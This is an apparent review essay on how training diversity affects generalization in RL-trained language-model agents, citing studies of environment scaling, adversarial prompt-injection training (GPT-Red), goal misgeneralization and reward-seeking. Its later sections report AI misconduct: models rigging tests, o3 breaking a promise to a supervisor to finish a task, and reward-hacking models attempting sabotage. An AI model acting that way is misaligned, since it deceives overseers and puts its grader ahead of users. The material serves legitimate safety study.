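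They then tested one property directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training episodes. For example, a household description might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. Scores in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The largest improvements were 8 to 10 points, but most scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning.

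This supports adding distractions, but it is weaker evidence that longer descriptions explain the benefit. If they did, ALFWorld should have benefited most, because its descriptions are the shortest. In the table's experiments, WebShop benefited most, although its descriptions were already long. A simpler explanation is that irrelevant text, like the random rectangles in CoinRun, makes it risky to rely on superficial patterns.

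The imitation stage reduced forgetting in the environments it covered but worsened it in Sokoban, which it didn't cover. After training on Sokoban, WebShop scores fell by 11% with the imitation stage and by 56% without it. After training on WebShop, Sokoban scores fell by 36% with the imitation stage and rose by 2% without it.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI). Training the larger model in one environment raised its score by an average of 41.5 points in that environment and 3.4 points in the other four. Scores in other environments rose in 15 of 20 cases.

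One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues' model had already practised in some of the test environments, so it had more to forget. Xi and colleagues' models started without this practice and could still pick up general habits, such as writing short, precise searches. Training on SearchQA raised their larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1.

Training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. Like the Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle, the agent had learned a shortcut that worked throughout training.

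Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Testing an agent on new tasks in a familiar environment can therefore greatly overestimate how well it will do in a new environment.

### Does a second environment help with a third?

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually kept most of what it had learned in the first environment. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training.

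But training in a second environment hardly improved performance in the remaining three. Averaged over all 20 ordered pairs of environments, it left scores there 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The choice of environments mattered more. Scores in the environments not used for training rose by an average of 15 points after training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA, but fell by an average of 5 after ALFWorld and then WebShop.

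Training on all five environments together gave consistently strong results across them. Training on them one at a time did about as well in the end, although ALFWorld and SearchQA skills faded more along the way. This shows that one agent can learn several tasks at once, but no environment was held out to test how well mixed training prepares an agent for a new one.

### More tasks or more worlds?

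Newer training collections are much larger. *EnvSched* (2026) lists three, with 85, 191 and 1,000 environments. The largest comes from *Agent World Model* (2026), which reports that agents trained on this collection can handle unfamiliar environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The paper describes the smaller gain from the second increase as diminishing returns, but that increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

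These counts can be hard to compare because "more environments" can mean several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers apply the term "environment scaling" to collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured such changes separately, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They defined the loss as −log(success rate) and fitted

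loss = *K* · *D*^(−*α*) + a minimum loss,

where *D* is the amount of one kind of data and *K* is a constant. A larger *α* means that the loss falls faster as *D* grows. The last column below shows how much of the removable loss disappears each time *D* doubles.

| What increases | *α* | Reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds (such as different apps, websites or software projects) | 0.44 | 26% |
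| Tool interfaces or rules within the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| Random seeds within the same world and rules | 0.07 | 5% |

In the clearest comparison, all agents trained in 64 environments with the same amount of computing. Agents trained on 64 variations of one software project solved 18.0% of tasks in new projects, while agents trained on eight variations of each of eight projects solved 26.1%. Adding tasks to increase variety brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

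However, new worlds give the most improvement per dollar only if each costs less than about $40, according to estimates by He and colleagues. A software project with working tests probably costs more than that, while a new task costs about 18 cents.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* that the best number of apps to train on depends on the number of training tasks. They generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps and trained 849 models on different selections. To save computing, they trained the models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning. With 64 to 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, it did best when they came from all 64. When 512 tasks are spread over 64 apps, there are only eight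 tasks per app, which may be too few for the model to learn how any of the apps works.

They also compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. The less varied set had 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each. The more varied set had 64 apps with 128 tasks each, repeated each task with four different databases, and added more irrelevant data. The table shows success rates on AppWorld, a test with unfamiliar apps.

| Model size | No extra training | Less varied | More varied |
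|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| 9 billion | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| 27 billion | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

Training on the more varied set helped more than training on the less varied one, but this difference was much smaller than the gain from training on either set, and it almost vanished for the largest model. On another test, ASTRA-Bench, the largest model did slightly worse after training on either set than with no extra training. The comparison also changed three things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the additional apps.

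In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents that learned to search one fictional world did equally well in others they had never seen. This rules out memorised facts as the explanation, but the new worlds came from the same generator as the training world, just as new CoinRun levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

Developers could also vary the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most training keeps the harness fixed even when the tasks and environments vary.

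### Training against a varied set of defenders

None of these environments includes an attacker. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Developers can train agents on recorded attacks, but an agent may learn to resist only those. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead trained a language model to invent attacks, then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model for public release.

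Each round of training works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker, GPT-Red, writes an attack. It may change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it can try out drafts on the defender.
3. The defender carries out its task with the final attack in place.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it gains nothing by simply refusing to work.
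5. Both models learn from the result.

Here the defenders are the varied population. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks, but with several it had to find each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Varying the defenders matters for GPT-5.6 because more varied attackers give it more varied practice.

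GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as OpenAI usually uses for a released model's reinforcement learning. In the scenarios of a 2025 public competition, it found more successful attacks than human experts had.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. For an in-distribution test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For out-of-distribution tests, they kept one dataset from each domain, and all of agentic coding, out of training.

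| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-back datasets and held-back domain | Resisted more than 50% on every test, and 89% on the best |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks that imitate the agent's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

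This is good evidence that the training carries over to new settings and new attacks, including attacks written by people. It doesn't show how much the variety of defenders contributed, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one.

A rate below 4% can still be a problem when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's products have other safeguards that this test left out, so the true figure could be much lower.

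The results also come from an easier test than the one that broke the Go defenses, where each new attacker trained against the finished program. GPT-Red could refine its attacks by trying them on GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for harmful information. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders.

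## Does diverse training fix what a system aims at, or can it make that worse?

Diverse training can correct what a system aims at if it includes situations where the intended goal and an unintended one call for different behavior, and if the reward favors the intended goal. Adding tasks without such situations leaves the unintended goal in place. It may even encourage reward-seeking, in which a system reasons about what the training process will score highly and acts on that, though the argument for this is mostly theoretical so far.

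### Running past the coin

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, under new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A delivery robot that drives smoothly to the wrong address may be an example, whereas one that skids on ice is failing to drive competently.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a game where a character runs through a level to reach a coin. They trained agents on levels with the coin at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

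Varying the rest of the level had not prevented this. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed it far less often, and more such levels helped further. In earlier experiments, CoinRun agents had needed thousands of extra levels to become good at finishing new ones. Correcting the goal took a much smaller change because that change varied the relevant feature, the coin's position.

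Diverse training is also partly responsible for goal misgeneralization, which, as Langosco and colleagues point out, requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills. An agent that has only memorised a series of moves gets stuck in a new level, so it can't pursue any goal there competently. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

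Varying the right feature a little during training isn't always enough to teach a system the intended goal. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept going there after the cheese moved. Training with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner helped more as the region grew, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

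Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way. Its training had not settled whether the goal was defined by color or shape. A developer who wants an agent to collect lines has to think of varying their color, and many similar confusions are possible.

### Finding the levels that separate two goals

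A developer may not know which unintended goal an agent is learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether developers could find the informative levels automatically by training on high-regret levels, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable score.

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner falls only 0.01 short of the best possible training average. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this mouse. If 90% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese somewhere else, the same mouse falls 0.9 short. The coverage bound allows exactly this shortfall, since mazes with the cheese elsewhere are 90 times as common in deployment as in training, and 90 × 0.01 = 0.9.

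The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. Suppose levels where the two goals require different behavior make up a smaller share of training than the shortfall from optimal performance that training allows. Then there is a policy that is nearly optimal in training but fully pursues the wrong goal in deployment. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this policy.

The second theorem concerns policies that nearly minimise worst-case regret. The corner-going mouse isn't one of them, because it has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. If a mouse can see the whole maze, some policy does as well as possible in every maze, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 in any deployment mixture of the same mazes. If the mouse can't see everything, the bound has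 to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested real training methods in three grid worlds. They varied how many of the training levels separated the goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested agents only on levels that did.

| Task | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
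| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, robust PLR and ACCEL both trained agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels separated the goals. Both methods found those levels and replayed them far more often than random sampling would have. Here, choosing environments for high regret changed what the agents pursued as well as how skilled they were.

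The results also depended on how well ACCEL could estimate regret. When it could compare the agent's score with the best possible score for each level, it was robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Developers rarely know the best possible score, so the practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. With that estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests.

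This probably happens because chests are scarce in the levels that separate the goals in that setting, so an agent seldom gets a high score by luck. If the best possible score is 3 but the agent averages 1 and has never scored higher, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is 2. ACCEL then concentrates on the wrong levels, and its ability to generate many similar levels seems to make this worse.

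Choosing levels by learnability might have a related weakness. A mouse that always goes to the corner almost never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so the levels that would correct it would score close to zero for learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied this method for goal misgeneralization.

Selecting levels by regret can't help if no training level separates the intended goal from the unintended one. When the starting share of such levels was zero, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization only if its random edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in those levels, even if they are rare and strange. If the grader mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, selecting more of those levels reinforces the wrong goal.

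### When the wrong goal is the reward itself

Moving the cheese corrects the mouse because going to the corner no longer earns a reward. This kind of correction can't work on a system whose goal is to please the grader, the process that scores its work, because in any training situation, pleasing the grader is by definition what earns the reward. A skilled reward-seeker can therefore have zero regret in every environment, however varied they are.

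Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means taking actions that score highly but that the designers didn't intend. A system can do either without the other:

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model rigs its code to pass the tests because it concludes that this will score highest | A model considers rigging the tests but solves the task properly because a grader would probably notice |
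| **No reward-seeking** | A boat in a racing game goes in circles to collect points, with no concept of a grader | A model solves the task as intended without thinking about its score |

The two models in the right-hand column may produce identical code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this is why a wider training distribution, the usual remedy for an unintended goal, may fail against reward-seeking. As long as the reward-seeker correctly predicts what the grader will reward, training cannot penalise it.

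A model that aims to do what the user asked can continue without a grader, but a reward-seeker then has no defined target. The two aims can also lead to different behavior when the grader is mistaken. Late in its training, one version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray text suggesting that a grader would reward even ones, and it answered 4.

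### Why more environments might favor reward-seeking

Varied training favors habits that work in many environments, and reasoning about the grader is one such habit. A toy mathematical model makes this argument more exact. It sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't:

average reward = *u* · *S* + (1 − *u*) · *L*,

where *u* is the probability of reward-seeking, *S* is the average reward when the system does it, and *L* is the average reward when it doesn't. *L* stands for "local skill", such as knowing which button to press on a particular website. At the start, *u* is tiny.

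As long as *S* is greater than *L*, training raises *u*. But practice also raises *L*, and once local skill catches up, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage. The outcome depends on the size of the initial gap, how rare reward-seeking is at first, and how quickly each skill improves with practice. If reward-seeking becomes common early enough, the system stops practising the alternative.

The number of environments matters because lessons can transfer between them. Suppose that what a system learns about reward-seeking in one environment applies fully in all the others, while skills specific to one environment don't transfer at all. Suppose also that training in each environment doubles the odds of reward-seeking before the local skills catch up. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, one environment raises them only to 2 to 1,000. Ten environments double them ten times, to 1,024 to 1,000,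 so the system seeks reward about half the time. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000,000, it takes 20 environments to get there.

This example simplifies the model's equations but keeps their main feature, a critical number of environments above which reward-seeking takes over. That number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at first. The result doesn't require perfect transfer. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where lessons transferred better between similar environments, reward-seeking still became more common as the environments became more varied, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills did.

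The model also assumes that:

- every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, with nothing in between;
- the effects of training in different environments simply add up;
- improving at the task in ordinary ways doesn't make reward-seeking attempts any better.

Dropping the last assumption would probably favor reward-seeking, since a model that reasons about its grader can also use what it knows about websites. A penalty for long reasoning would work against reward-seeking.

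A bigger problem is that the model treats everything other than reward-seeking as local. Arithmetic is useful almost everywhere, and so is the habit of working out what the user wants and doing it. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, reward-seeking has no advantage over that habit, and training on more varied environments doesn't give it one. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders are flawed, or where guessing what a grader checks is easier than understanding the request. So a hundred new environments with careless graders may be more dangerous than a hundred with accurate ones, a difference that counting environments doesn't capture.

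*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general account called trait selection decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

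If a system trains in ten times as many environments on the same compute budget, it gets a tenth as much practice in each one. Skills specific to one environment develop more slowly, but a habit that works everywhere gets practice in every episode. A similar dilution may help explain why transformers trained on many tasks learn a general method instead of memorising the tasks. If so, the same process that makes varied training useful for robustness also favors reward-seeking.

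Apollo Research reports that experiments with several training pipelines and models support the framework. This is important evidence, beyond the toy model, that the framework describes how traits spread. To show that more varied environments make a frontier model more reward-seeking, researchers would still need to compare two copies of the model trained for equally long on different numbers of environments with equally accurate graders.

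### Does reward-seeking increase during real training?

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking at several points in a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behavior changes too:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, describing a world where the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
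2. Write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare the styles they use.

For a coding style *f*, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

If the copies use the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. They made the grader's preferences conflict with another authority's because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

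As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the strength of this trend varied between sets. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law.

The results were more serious in a test of honesty, where the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can't finish its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

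| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behavior, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it behave well. This suggests that the model's good behavior depended on what it expected the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post about the same study, reports a similar result from a second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies a report.

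There is good reason to think the method measures something real. The researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

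But the o3 experiment compares shorter training with longer training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Its result is consistent with the toy model, but also with long training making reward-seeking more common regardless of variety. The reward-hacking result suggests another possible cause, since training that rewards cheating seems to make a model focus more on its grader in general.

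*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers, and did not replicate the increase. This was one person's small project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning on such tasks produces a reward-seeker. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, too few kinds of environment, or graders that were harder to fool. An experiment that varied these one at a time could show which matters.

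### Varying the situations in safety training

The environments in these studies mostly test whether a model can do a job. Safety training can also be varied, by using a range of situations where a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one would act differently. These situations play the same role as the CoinRun levels with a moved coin.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack in coding environments and then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chats, but not when they worked as agents. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. Adding more chat prompts probably would not have fixed the problem, because a model can be polite in every chat and still sabotage code. Similarly, adding more CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would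 not teach an agent to seek the coin rather than just move right.

OpenAI has tried a broader version, using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios in health, science, education and other fields to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). It tested the resulting models on more than 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behavior. On most benchmarks, they did better than models given other training that used the same amount of computing.

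Outside researchers have partly reproduced this. OpenAI's training data isn't public, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own scenarios and trained a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in fields it hadn't trained on and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it got better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character.

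The same training had much weaker effects on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic scenarios weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible and imply that scenario quality matters as well as variety. Comparing this training with ordinary reinforcement learning can't show how much of the benefit came from variety. Measuring that would require training one model on scenarios from many fields and another on the same number of scenarios from a single field.

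It is also hard to know what the models learned. A reward-seeking model that has learned that graders like honesty will answer honestly on a benchmark, and training it on more fields may only teach it that graders like honesty in those fields too. Højmark and colleagues cite a study that gives this worry some early support. In it, alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

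To check this, researchers could use the same document method to teach a model trained on beneficial scenarios that its grader now rewards finishing the task by any means, but that its developers still want honesty. If the model still keeps its promises, the training probably changed more than its beliefs about graders.
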